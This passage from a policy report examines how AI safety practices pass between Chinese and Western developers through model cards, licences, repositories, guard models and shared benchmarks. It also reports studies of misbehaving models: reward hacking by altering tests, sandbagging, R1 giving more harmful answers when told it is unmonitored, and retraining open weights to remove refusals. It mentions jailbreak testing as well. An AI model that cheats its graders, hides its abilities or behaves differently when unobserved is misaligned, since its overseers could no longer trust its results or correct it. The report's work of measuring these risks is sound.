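| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |

The six Western companies in the table average about 31. IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that also focus on business customers. The widest gap in the index was between companies that sell to cautious corporate buyers and almost everyone else. That fits the idea that customers can spread a disclosure practice without any contact between rival laboratories.

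The industry average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some of the decline occurred because the researchers revised the index's items and replaced some of the companies. Without the four companies scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the image company Midjourney), the 2025 average would have been about 49. Still, Meta's drop fits poorly with any theory in which Chinese developers learn openness from Western ones. Many Chinese laboratories had built on Meta's Llama models, and Meta was becoming more secretive just as those laboratories became prominent.

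The Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index ranks companies differently because it grades what they do about risk as well as what they disclose. A company can explain in detail how it built a model but disclose little about whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic came top of both lists among the companies in the table, and xAI and Mistral did badly in both. But DeepSeek, which had scored slightly higher than Meta for transparency, failed on safety. Alibaba scored lower than DeepSeek for transparency but received a better safety grade.

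Transparency scores can depend on fine judgements, as DeepSeek's disclosures about training data show. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* credits the company with explaining how it acquired the data for its V3 model, but faults it for not separating the web data it had collected itself from datasets that others had compiled, such as collections of e-books.

The same report quotes a DeepSeek statement that bears directly on how safety behaviour spreads. DeepSeek said that some web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it accepted that its model might have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding text from OpenAI's models during the "cooldown", the last phase of the initial training. The denial covers only OpenAI's output and only that phase.

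A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its way of refusing requests along with its facts. Chae and colleagues call this a hidden heritage problem. Developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard form, so outsiders can't tell whether a model's caution comes from its developer's own safety work. A Chinese model that declines a request in the same phrases as ChatGPT may have absorbed them from the web. In that case, ChatGPT's behaviour has spread to China without the practice of testing and training for safety.

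DeepSeek made the statement in a supplement to its paper on the R1 model, which the journal *Nature* published in September 2025, about eight months after the model's release. The supplement also contained safety results that had been missing at launch. According to *Nature*, DeepSeek added details about its data and the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. This is one of the clearer cases of a developer channel changing what a Chinese company disclosed, because the timing fits and there is a known request from identifiable people. However, it is a single case, and the request came too late to influence the release.

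### Three release documents side by side

Averages can hide how much individual documents differ, so the next table compares DeepSeek's original card for R1 (January 2025), OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (August 2025) and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025). R1 and gpt-oss are open-weight, while Claude Opus 4 is closed.

| Item | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI gpt-oss | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
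| Replies to harmful requests | No results | Tested | Tested |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | No results | Tested | Tested |
| Help with biological weapons | No results | Tested, including after hostile retraining | Tested against a company threshold |
| Hacking ability | No results | Tested, including after hostile retraining | Tested |
| Role of the tests in the release | None stated | OpenAI judged the risk low enough to publish the weights | Anthropic added stricter safeguards |

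DeepSeek's model card is a competent guide for engineers, with performance scores, instructions for running the model and recommended settings. The longer technical report released with it mentions safety training, but mostly as a step in training the model. DeepSeek explains there that R1 did worse than an earlier model on a Chinese factual quiz because safety training had made it refuse some questions, but the report does not show how much safer the model became. DeepSeek has since promised to include a safety statement in future model cards.

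Comparing R1 with gpt-oss is more informative than comparing it with Claude, because OpenAI also released the weights of gpt-oss. Someone could retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so OpenAI did this itself, training a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. An open-weight developer in China could run the same kind of test, so open release can't explain why R1's model card had no safety results.

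The effort each test requires may explain more of the difference. Testing replies to harmful requests takes a set of prompts and some computing time, while OpenAI's test needed a separate training project and specialists to interpret the results. If Ding is right that complex safeguards spread through people who work together, the simpler tests should appear in Chinese release documents first. The three documents that SemiAnalysis found with cyber or biological tests suggest the harder tests had only begun to appear by September 2026.

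Chinese models also influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI compared its retrained model with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and found that the Chinese models already came close to its own on many of the biology tests. It argued that releasing gpt-oss would therefore add little to the danger. The Chinese companies had supplied a baseline for an American safety assessment without adopting or offering any safety practice. But if each developer measures its risk against what others have already released, the acceptable level of risk can rise with every release.

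Anthropic's system card is the longest of the three and covers subjects that the other two barely touch, such as whether the model tries to deceive people or avoid being shut down. Unlike a table of scores, it also shows how a test result affected a decision. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections.

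### A Chinese release with more to report

By August 2026 at least one Chinese company was publishing more about its models' hacking abilities. Z.ai had given no hacking results for GLM-5.2, but it reported several for the next version, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a working attack on a real flaw, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

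These results don't obviously belong under safety. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so a high score also showed that the product worked. Defenders want a model that finds flaws before criminals do. The same 84.5% could appear in an advertisement or a risk assessment, and only the developer's response shows whether it treats the score as a selling point or a risk.

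Z.ai delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk and gave access only to selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The system card for Claude Opus 4 relies on a published rule, but Z.ai had no frontier safety framework, so an outsider could not tell what score would have led it to hold back the weights or what would persuade it to release them. Still, Z.ai made a sacrifice it had not promised on paper, which makes its caution harder to dismiss as show.

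The release also dealt with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to earn a high score in training without doing the task. A model asked to repair a program might alter the test that checks the repair. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai studied these attempts and tried to prevent them. The company built each automatic grader without showing it the official solution. It accepted a grader's verdict only if the grader had passed a correct solution and failed both an untouched task and a half-finished one.

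Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 has a section on reward hacking, a subject the Chinese release also covers. Western safety researchers worry about it because a model that learns to cheat its graders may also learn to mislead the people who supervise it. But a model that cheats in training is also a worse product, and every company that trains models with graders will run into the problem. Z.ai had ample reason to work on it even if nobody there had read a Western system card.

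## What repositories and licences carry

A Western start-up can build a product on Qwen without reading anything Alibaba has published about the model's safety. Repositories therefore bring Chinese and Western developers into contact even when nobody is looking for safety advice. Chinese models have led downloads since 2025, although estimates of their share range from 17% to 56%.

### How much contact there is

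Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found the lowest figure. They had Hugging Face's internal records, so they could exclude repeat downloads by the same user on the same day. They also counted only models less than a year old, because software keeps downloading old models automatically long after people have stopped using them. By this count, Chinese models received 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American models received 15.8%.

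Both shares are low because more than half of the downloads went to accounts with no clear country. Many of these accounts repackage models that others built. For example, a version of Qwen downloaded from the community account of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, counts for that account and not for China. That account received 16.4% of the total.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives much higher figures from the same project: 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States in 2025, again for models in their first year. These probably come from the project's public dashboard, which Longpre and colleagues describe as less precise because it can't remove repeat downloads. The Decoder's figures imply about 6.1 billion downloads in one year, whereas Longpre and colleagues, after removing repeats, counted 2.2 billion in more than five years.

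Two other estimates differ in scope. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the past year, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models, excluding image generators and other specialised systems. It counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones between November 2023 and March 2026.

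| Source | Period | China | United States | China's part of the two-country total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Hugging Face and daily.dev | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| The Decoder | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | 61% |

Most of the disagreement disappears in the last column, which excludes Europe and accounts without a country. Chinese models lead on every count, but their lead ranges from 8% to 59%.

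Alibaba's own download figure is harder to reconcile with the others. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports the company's claim that its models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand recorded about 154 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a rate of roughly 920 million in six months. Alibaba may be counting other repositories and more types of model.

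Downloads are also a poor measure of contact between countries. They record where a company built the model, so a student in Beijing who downloads Qwen adds to the Chinese total without any contact with the West. Automated tests inflate the numbers for small models, while a company that downloads a model once may serve it to millions of customers.

Derivatives, which are models made by retraining, combining or converting an existing one, are more informative because someone had to work on the original. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, nearly all of them based on Qwen. A Stanford analysis put the share at 63% in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

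The number of Qwen derivatives depends on the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted 113,000, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen. By August the narrower count had apparently reached 151,448, while Alibaba was claiming more than 300,000.

The August figure comes from The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which also contains the most direct evidence of contact across the Pacific. Most American open-weight models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion weights were built on Chinese ones. American developers have therefore worked with Chinese models for months at a time. Whether they picked up any safety practices depends on what comes with the model files.

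### What travels with a download

| Part of the developer's safety work | Does the user get it with the weights? |
|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes, until someone retrains it |
| Protection against hidden code in the file | Yes, if the file format provides it |
| Model card and licence | Usually, but people who repost the model may leave them out |
| Filters on the developer's servers | No |
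| Monitoring for misuse | No |
| Account bans | No |
| Later corrections | Only by downloading a new version |

DeepSeek's R1 shows the difference between trained refusals and filters. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it start to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and then replace the text with an apology. A filter outside the model was deleting the answers. People who ran R1 on their own computers didn't have that filter, but the model still often refused or repeated the official line because DeepSeek had trained it to.

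DeepSeek later described a similar arrangement for dangerous requests in the supplement to its *Nature* paper. A keyword search flags suspicious conversations, and another model reviews them. Anyone who downloads R1 gets neither step and has to build a replacement.

Users can also remove behaviour that was trained into a model they download. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. The same method can remove a model's refusals to help with weapons, which is why OpenAI tested a retrained version of gpt-oss before releasing the original.

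The lack of outside filters can also help defenders. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company asked leading closed models to analyse the attack code, but their safeguards blocked the work. The AI Wire reports that it finished the analysis with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The American company turned to a Chinese model partly because it could run the model without the provider's restrictions.

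### Behaviour without its documentation

Whoever converts or retrains a model writes a new page for it, and the original developer has no say in what goes on it. Many people convert models to GGUF, a format suited to ordinary computers. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba had published 54 of these, so other people were responsible for documenting the remaining 99.8%.

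Conversion often includes quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory. This can change some of the model's answers. A safety result for the original model is therefore only indirect evidence about the version people use, even if the new page copies the result correctly. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in such repackaging accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads.

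Hugging Face has a tag for naming the model that another model was built from, but it relies on uploaders to fill it in. If they don't, a user may have no easy way to learn that an apparently American model started as Qwen. The model still has whatever refusals and ways of handling political topics survived the retraining.

Distillation makes the inheritance harder to trace because it copies no weights. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. DeepSeek did this with R1, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. R1 went through a final round of reinforcement learning, meant partly to make it less harmful. The smaller models skipped that round. They share R1's name and much of its style of reasoning, so a user could easily assume they had received the same safety training.

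*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that some traits can pass between models through data that appears unrelated to them. The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A developer who read the lists to check them would have found only numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, so it is a greater concern among the many derivatives of a single family such as Qwen than between, say, Claude and Kimi.

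### A safety clause that spread and then disappeared

Licences are easier to trace than behaviour because lawyers copy text from one licence to another. The idea of using licences to prevent harm came from *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020), which proposed putting limits on use into software licences so that courts could enforce them. Many organisations had already published ethical guidelines for AI, but these were not legally binding.

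This became practical in 2022 with the OpenRAIL licences, which let people use and modify a model freely except for a list of forbidden purposes. BigScience, an international research project that Hugging Face coordinated, wrote one for its language model BLOOM. In August 2022 the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a closely related licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). Anyone who distributed a modified version had to apply the same restrictions to it. In July 2023 Meta similarly released Llama 2 with a use policy that banned military applications and weapons development, among other things.

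DeepSeek (2023) adopted a licence of this kind, dated 23 October 2023. Its list of forbidden uses closely follows the one for Stable Diffusion:

| Forbidden use in the Stable Diffusion licence | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|
| Breaking the law | Kept and extended to infringing other people's rights |
| Exploiting or harming minors | Same words |
| Spreading false information to harm others | Same words |
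| Spreading personal information that could harm someone | Kept, but the test is authorisation, not harm |
| Defamation and harassment | Same words |
| Fully automated decisions that damage legal rights | Same words |
| Discrimination based on behaviour or personality | Same words |
| Exploiting vulnerable groups | Same words |
| Discrimination based on legally protected traits | Same words |
| Giving medical advice | Dropped |
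| Use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum | Dropped |
| No equivalent | Added: any military use |
| No equivalent | Added: "inappropriate content" under applicable regulations |

DeepSeek's licence keeps nine of the eleven original items, seven of them word for word and all in the same order. The introduction shows that DeepSeek worked from the Stable Diffusion licence, a member of the OpenRAIL family. It keeps that licence's sentences but removes the references to artists and to generating "art and content".

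This is the clearest evidence so far of a safety measure passing from one group to the other through a developer channel. The original predates DeepSeek's text, and the wording is too close for coincidence. Diplomacy is an unlikely cause, since DeepSeek's text is dated nine days before governments opened their first AI safety summit, in Britain. Chinese law probably explains the addition about inappropriate content, because national rules on generative AI had taken effect that August, but it can't explain the seven identical clauses.

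The ban on military use is harder to trace. DeepSeek could have taken it from Meta, but Zhipu's March 2023 licence for ChatGLM-6B also prohibited military use and anything that might undermine China's national security and unity. Chinese developers were already writing their own use restrictions. DeepSeek borrowed a particular list and method, but it can't have needed a foreign licence to get the idea of restricting use.

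*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) also lists MiniMax-01 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large among the models with use-restriction licences. But the list of restrictions that DeepSeek copied reflects the worries of 2022. It covers defamation and discrimination in detail but doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, which it restricts only as far as its general ban on breaking the law applies to them.

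DeepSeek still used this licence for its V3 model in December 2024. Less than a month later it released R1 under the MIT licence, and ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* confirms that the file contains the standard MIT text. The change removed the list of forbidden uses and the rule that models distilled from DeepSeek's output must carry the same restrictions. DeepSeek now expressly invited people to use R1 to train other models.

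The other leading Chinese families have similarly loose terms:

| Model | Licence | Forbidden harmful uses | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | None | Keep the copyright notice |
| Recent open Qwen models | Mostly Apache 2.0 | None | Keep notices and mark changes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Modified MIT | None | Very large products must display the model's name |
| GLM-5 | MIT | None | Keep the copyright notice |

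Moonshot's licence condition for Kimi applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*. The condition protects the brand and doesn't address safety. Alibaba has a separate use policy, but Apache 2.0 doesn't oblige someone who downloads Qwen to follow it.

The reason for the change was probably commercial. Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that restrictive terms make a company's IT department more likely to reject Llama or Google's Gemma. A Chinese developer that wants to attract foreign users despite their doubts about its origin has a strong incentive to remove any other obstacle.

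Western developers have also moved away from these clauses. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, seven months after R1, but France's Mistral had used the same licence since 2023, so OpenAI was not necessarily following a Chinese example. According to Longpre and colleagues, models whose licences included a use policy fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) had described use-restriction licences as the second most common type, and growing. McDuff and colleagues later found them on 12.1% of models, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. These shares must refer to the roughly 650,000 models that had a licence, since another million had none.

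The world probably lost very little protection when DeepSeek dropped its use-restriction clause, because nobody seems to have enforced one. No developer of an open-weight model is known to have taken a user to court for breaking a use restriction. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for detecting violations "severely lacking", since a program can scan code for a licensed model but can't detect what someone is doing with it on a private server.

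Even when a violation is known, it can be hard to tell who may sue. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) gives a hypothetical case in which BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone. The licence leaves unclear whether the victim, BigScience or the company in between could sue. DeepSeek's version added a further obstacle for foreigners by giving the courts in Hangzhou exclusive jurisdiction.

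In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers connected to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta said that this broke its use policy, but it could not take the model back and could do little beyond objecting. It soon changed the policy to allow American defence agencies to use Llama.

### Safety tools in both directions

Developers also share software and data made for safety, and some of these tools have fared better than the licence clause. The most successful is safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022. Many earlier model files used a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file, so an attacker could hide a virus in a model. A safetensors file contains only the weights and a description of them, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file.

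DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their weights in the safetensors format, as do Meta and Mistral. Longpre and colleagues could read model size from safetensors information for 23.6% of the models in their sample, which gives a rough minimum for the format's use. The sample includes models from as early as 2020, before the format existed, so the share among recent models should be much higher.

No law or summit required developers to switch to safetensors. The files also load quickly and work with the standard tools, so developers have a reason to use them even if they never think about viruses. As Rogers would predict, a safety measure spreads easily when it also saves time. But the format protects only the computer that runs the model, and does not stop a user from asking the model for help with a bomb.

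Other tools replace the filters that stay behind on the developer's servers. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a small language model that labels a user's request or another model's answer as safe or unsafe. A company can place it in front of any chatbot, including a Chinese one.

Alibaba released its own version, Qwen3Guard, in September 2025. It comes in three sizes, covers 119 languages and dialects, and adds a "controversial" label for cases that reasonable companies might judge differently. One variant checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. Alibaba's report compares Qwen3Guard with several versions of Llama Guard, so its developers knew Meta's work and tried to outperform it. This is good evidence that Llama Guard influenced the design, although Alibaba also needed filters to comply with Chinese content rules.

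Those rules may have influenced the product. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which Alibaba defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures. A Western company that installs the filter will get this category along with the ones for violence and self-harm. The company would need to test whether the filter blocks only political falsehoods or also truths that Beijing dislikes.

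Datasets are the best example of a safety resource travelling in both directions. In 2023, researchers at Peking University published BeaverTails, a collection of more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs. People had labelled each pair as safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into 14 categories of harm. Many of the questions came from hostile prompts that Anthropic had collected and published in the United States, and the answers came from Alpaca, a Stanford model based on Meta's Llama. PKU-SafeRLHF, a larger dataset from the same group, uses 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

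American laboratories then used the Chinese data, which had Chinese labels based on American prompts, to test their own safety filters. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tested WildGuard on both collections in 2024, and IBM did the same with Granite Guardian. Alibaba in turn tested its filter Qwen3Guard on both collections and on WildGuard's own test set.

This exchange meets the report's standard for the spread of a practice more fully than the download figures do, because each group knowingly used the other's work to find harmful output. But most of the people involved were safety researchers, and testing a filter is easier than holding back a profitable model. Peking University's licence for the data also forbids commercial use, which discourages companies from training products on it.

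### Barriers to contact

Governments and companies have been restricting these channels even as traffic has grown. China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, so developers there rely on unofficial mirror sites or on ModelScope. Alibaba publishes Qwen on both platforms, and DeepSeek has more followers on Hugging Face than any other organisation, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. The block has therefore done little to keep Chinese models from foreigners, and is more of a nuisance for Chinese engineers who want to browse Western models, documentation and discussions.

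American companies restrict access from their side. OpenAI cut off developers in China from its paid API in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Everyone abroad can also lose access suddenly. Rai mentions a brief ban on foreign use of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

These restrictions make the exchange uneven. Western developers can study China's best open-weight models directly. Chinese developers can do the same with Llama or gpt-oss, but they know the strongest American models mainly through papers and system cards, unless they get around the bans. They can read how Anthropic tests Claude but can't openly check how well the safeguards work. On Ding's account of nuclear safety, this favours the spread of simple ideas over skills people learn by practice.

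China may make its AI models harder to export. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The full list also covers biomedicine and solar power, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* counts 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies on it. The draft would regulate the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of the same models through an app or online service.

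Open release remains possible. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to Chinese state television announced less than a week after the proposal that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. But a rule that pushed companies from publishing weights to offering online services would reduce foreign scrutiny of their models as well as technology exports.

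The United States is discouraging the use of Chinese models. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November, officials were considering a rule that would make American companies state on their websites whether they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to "name and shame" them without a ban, and says it was unclear whether the plan had much support.

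Airbnb would be among the companies affected, since Qwen helps run its customer service agent. Two members of Congress had already written to Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb replied that it relied mostly on American models and accessed any Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026).

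Disclosure would give researchers a list of Western companies that use Chinese models, which download counts can't provide. The plan as reported would only require companies to say whether a model is Chinese. It would be more useful for safety if they also had to say which version they used, what filters they had added and whether they had tested the result.

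## The safety tests each side uses

Chinese organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour mostly use benchmarks built in the West. In the safety supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek (2025) scored the model on six public benchmarks, none of them Chinese, and compared it with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

### How DeepSeek tested R1

The table gives safety scores as percentages, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

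| Test | Made by | What it measures | R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere | Replies to plainly dangerous requests, such as on suicide or fraud | 97.5 | 100 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| BBQ | New York University | Social bias | 96.6 | 92.1 | 97.3 | 95.1 |
| Anthropic Red Team | Anthropic | Replies to prompts that people wrote to provoke a model | 96.2 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
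| XSTest | Bocconi University and others | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 95.3 | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Researchers in Abu Dhabi and Melbourne | Replies to requests covering 61 types of risk | 94.8 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 90.6 |
| HarmBench | Center for AI Safety and American universities | Replies to harmful requests, including breaches of copyright | 89.3 | 83.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 |

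R1's average of 95.0% is slightly above Claude's 94.6%, but only because of the filter on DeepSeek's own servers. Without the filter, as in the downloadable version, R1's HarmBench score falls from 89.3% to 35.0% and its average to 85.9%, the lowest of the four.

DeepSeek blames the low HarmBench score on copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". But copyright accounts for only a quarter of the text tasks in the full HarmBench set, and the unfiltered R1 failed 65% of the time. Unless DeepSeek used an unusual sample, many of the failures must have involved something else. The score rose to 58% when DeepSeek graded only the final answer, so R1 often wrote harmful material in its visible reasoning and then left it out of the reply.

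The four models score about the same on the five tests other than HarmBench, averaging between 95.6% and 96.8%. DeepSeek copied four of the six sets of scores from HELM, a public evaluation site at Stanford University, rather than running those tests itself. A Chinese company thus used an American university's tests of its model as evidence of safety.

DeepSeek may have included HarmBench because critics had already used it against R1. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 HarmBench prompts on the model soon after its release, and it blocked none of them. The timing fits this explanation, but HarmBench was already a common choice, and *Nature*'s reviewers would have expected tests they knew.

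DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, from terrorism to marital fidelity. Its staff then translated the questions into English, for a total of 1,120. Without its filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them, compared with 10.7% for Claude and 9.0% for o1. The filter cut R1's unsafe rate to 8.5% but raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%.

DeepSeek used GPT-4o, an American model, to identify unsafe answers. It reports that the model's labels matched those of human graders more than 95% of the time in a sample. OpenAI's idea of harm therefore had some influence even on a test that DeepSeek wrote itself.

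The instructions for DeepSeek's filter show more Chinese influence. They require the reviewing model to enforce local laws and policies and to block advice on getting around network restrictions. They forbid predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes that might cause panic. They also ban help with making weapons and controlled biochemicals, so the filter covers both Chinese and Western ideas of safety.

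All these tests examine how R1 responds, mainly whether it refuses harmful requests. They don't measure how much it could help someone who had removed the refusals, which is the more important question for an open-weight model.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk assessment

Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to measure dangerous abilities in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers 18 models, eight from DeepSeek and Alibaba and ten from Western companies. The paper examines seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication (a model copying itself to other machines) and collusion between AI agents.

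The laboratory took most of its biology tests from abroad. WMDP, from the Center for AI Safety and its partners, has multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for making weapons. LAB-Bench, from the American research organisation FutureHouse, tests practical laboratory biology. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find a mistake planted in a set of laboratory instructions. The Shanghai researchers ran all three on Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They needed no agreement with Britain to use it because the institute had published the code.

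The origin of one persuasion experiment is even clearer. A model tried to change another model's vote on Californian ballot measures, such as one exempting app-based delivery companies from giving drivers employee benefits. The laboratory took these measures from OpenAI's public collection of tests, and a Chinese team would be unlikely to have picked them independently.

Some tests reached Shanghai within months. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published MASK, a test of honesty, in March 2025, and the Shanghai researchers had finished using it by 10 July. MASK first asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else. The honesty score is:

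honesty = (cases where the statement under pressure matches the belief) / (cases where the model takes a clear position both times)

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 93.5%, GPT-4o 50.9% and R1 48.0%. The score doesn't depend on whether a model's belief is true, so a model with false beliefs can still be rated honest.

A lab that borrows a test also takes on its weaknesses. On the biology part of WMDP, all 18 models beat the expert score of 60.5%, which came from only two people. Even a small Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 73.5%. WMDP's creators had removed the most sensitive material before publishing it, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could help make a weapon. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges that the most direct method would be to measure how much better people do with a model's help, but it used automated tests instead. Automated tests are easier to copy than trials with volunteers,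 as Ding's work on nuclear safeguards would suggest.

The laboratory's own additions vary in quality. One experiment tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities. The researchers told each model to aim for a particular score and checked how close it came. But a model that underperforms on request is following instructions rather than deceiving anyone, so the models that followed instructions best looked the most suspicious.

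A more useful experiment gave models the same hostile prompts twice, once telling them they were being monitored and once telling them they weren't. R1 gave harmful answers 13% of the time when told it was being monitored and 35% when told it wasn't. Most other models changed little. Meta's Llama Guard graded the answers.

The most substantial addition is PACEbench, a hacking test. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the laboratory developed it with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences because existing tests were too easy or artificial. The laboratory also used Stanford's Cybench, whose 40 puzzles each test a few skills in isolation. PACEbench puts real, known software flaws on a network. In the harder versions, the model must find the vulnerable machines among harmless ones, use one machine to reach the next, or get past a firewall. In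 2025, several models could exploit a single flaw, but none completed a full attack.

Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026). They added 17 scenarios to PACEbench, for a total of 32, and kept Cybench. They tested 13 newer models, including ones from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent, so the assessment now covered most of the leading Chinese developers. They also added an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training on a small amount of bad data makes a model dishonest in unrelated areas. Western researchers had described the effect a year earlier.

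No Chinese rule required tests of this kind. Diplomacy may have made the subject respectable enough for a state-backed laboratory to study, but the questions, software and graders came from public repositories and papers.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI repeats many of the same tests at intervals to show how risks change. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform started in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform covers hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

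The platform gives each model one score for capability and another for safety. A model that can do more dangerous things and has weaker safeguards counts as a higher risk. This avoids a problem with the R1 supplement, where a model could score well simply by refusing, whatever its capabilities.

Concordia, like Shanghai, uses WMDP, Cybench, LAB-Bench, BioLP-Bench and MASK. It also uses CyberSecEval 2, a hacking test from Meta, and StrongREJECT, an American test with which Concordia tries 31 ways of getting around a model's safeguards. One of its few Chinese tests, SciKnowEval from Zhejiang University, includes harmful science questions that a model should refuse.

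Shared tests let researchers check one group's warning levels against another's results. Shanghai AI Lab proposed an early warning when a model's safety score on Cybench falls below 0.6. If that score is the failure rate, as in the lab's biology tests, the warning starts when a model solves more than 40% of the puzzles. Concordia's first report found that the best success rate on Cybench had risen within a year from 25% to 40%, exactly that limit. The comparison is rough because the two groups ran the test separately, and small differences in the tools given to a model can change its score.

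Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records the launch of version 2.0 on 19 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. By then Concordia was publishing regular reports on the results, which was rare for Chinese safety tests.

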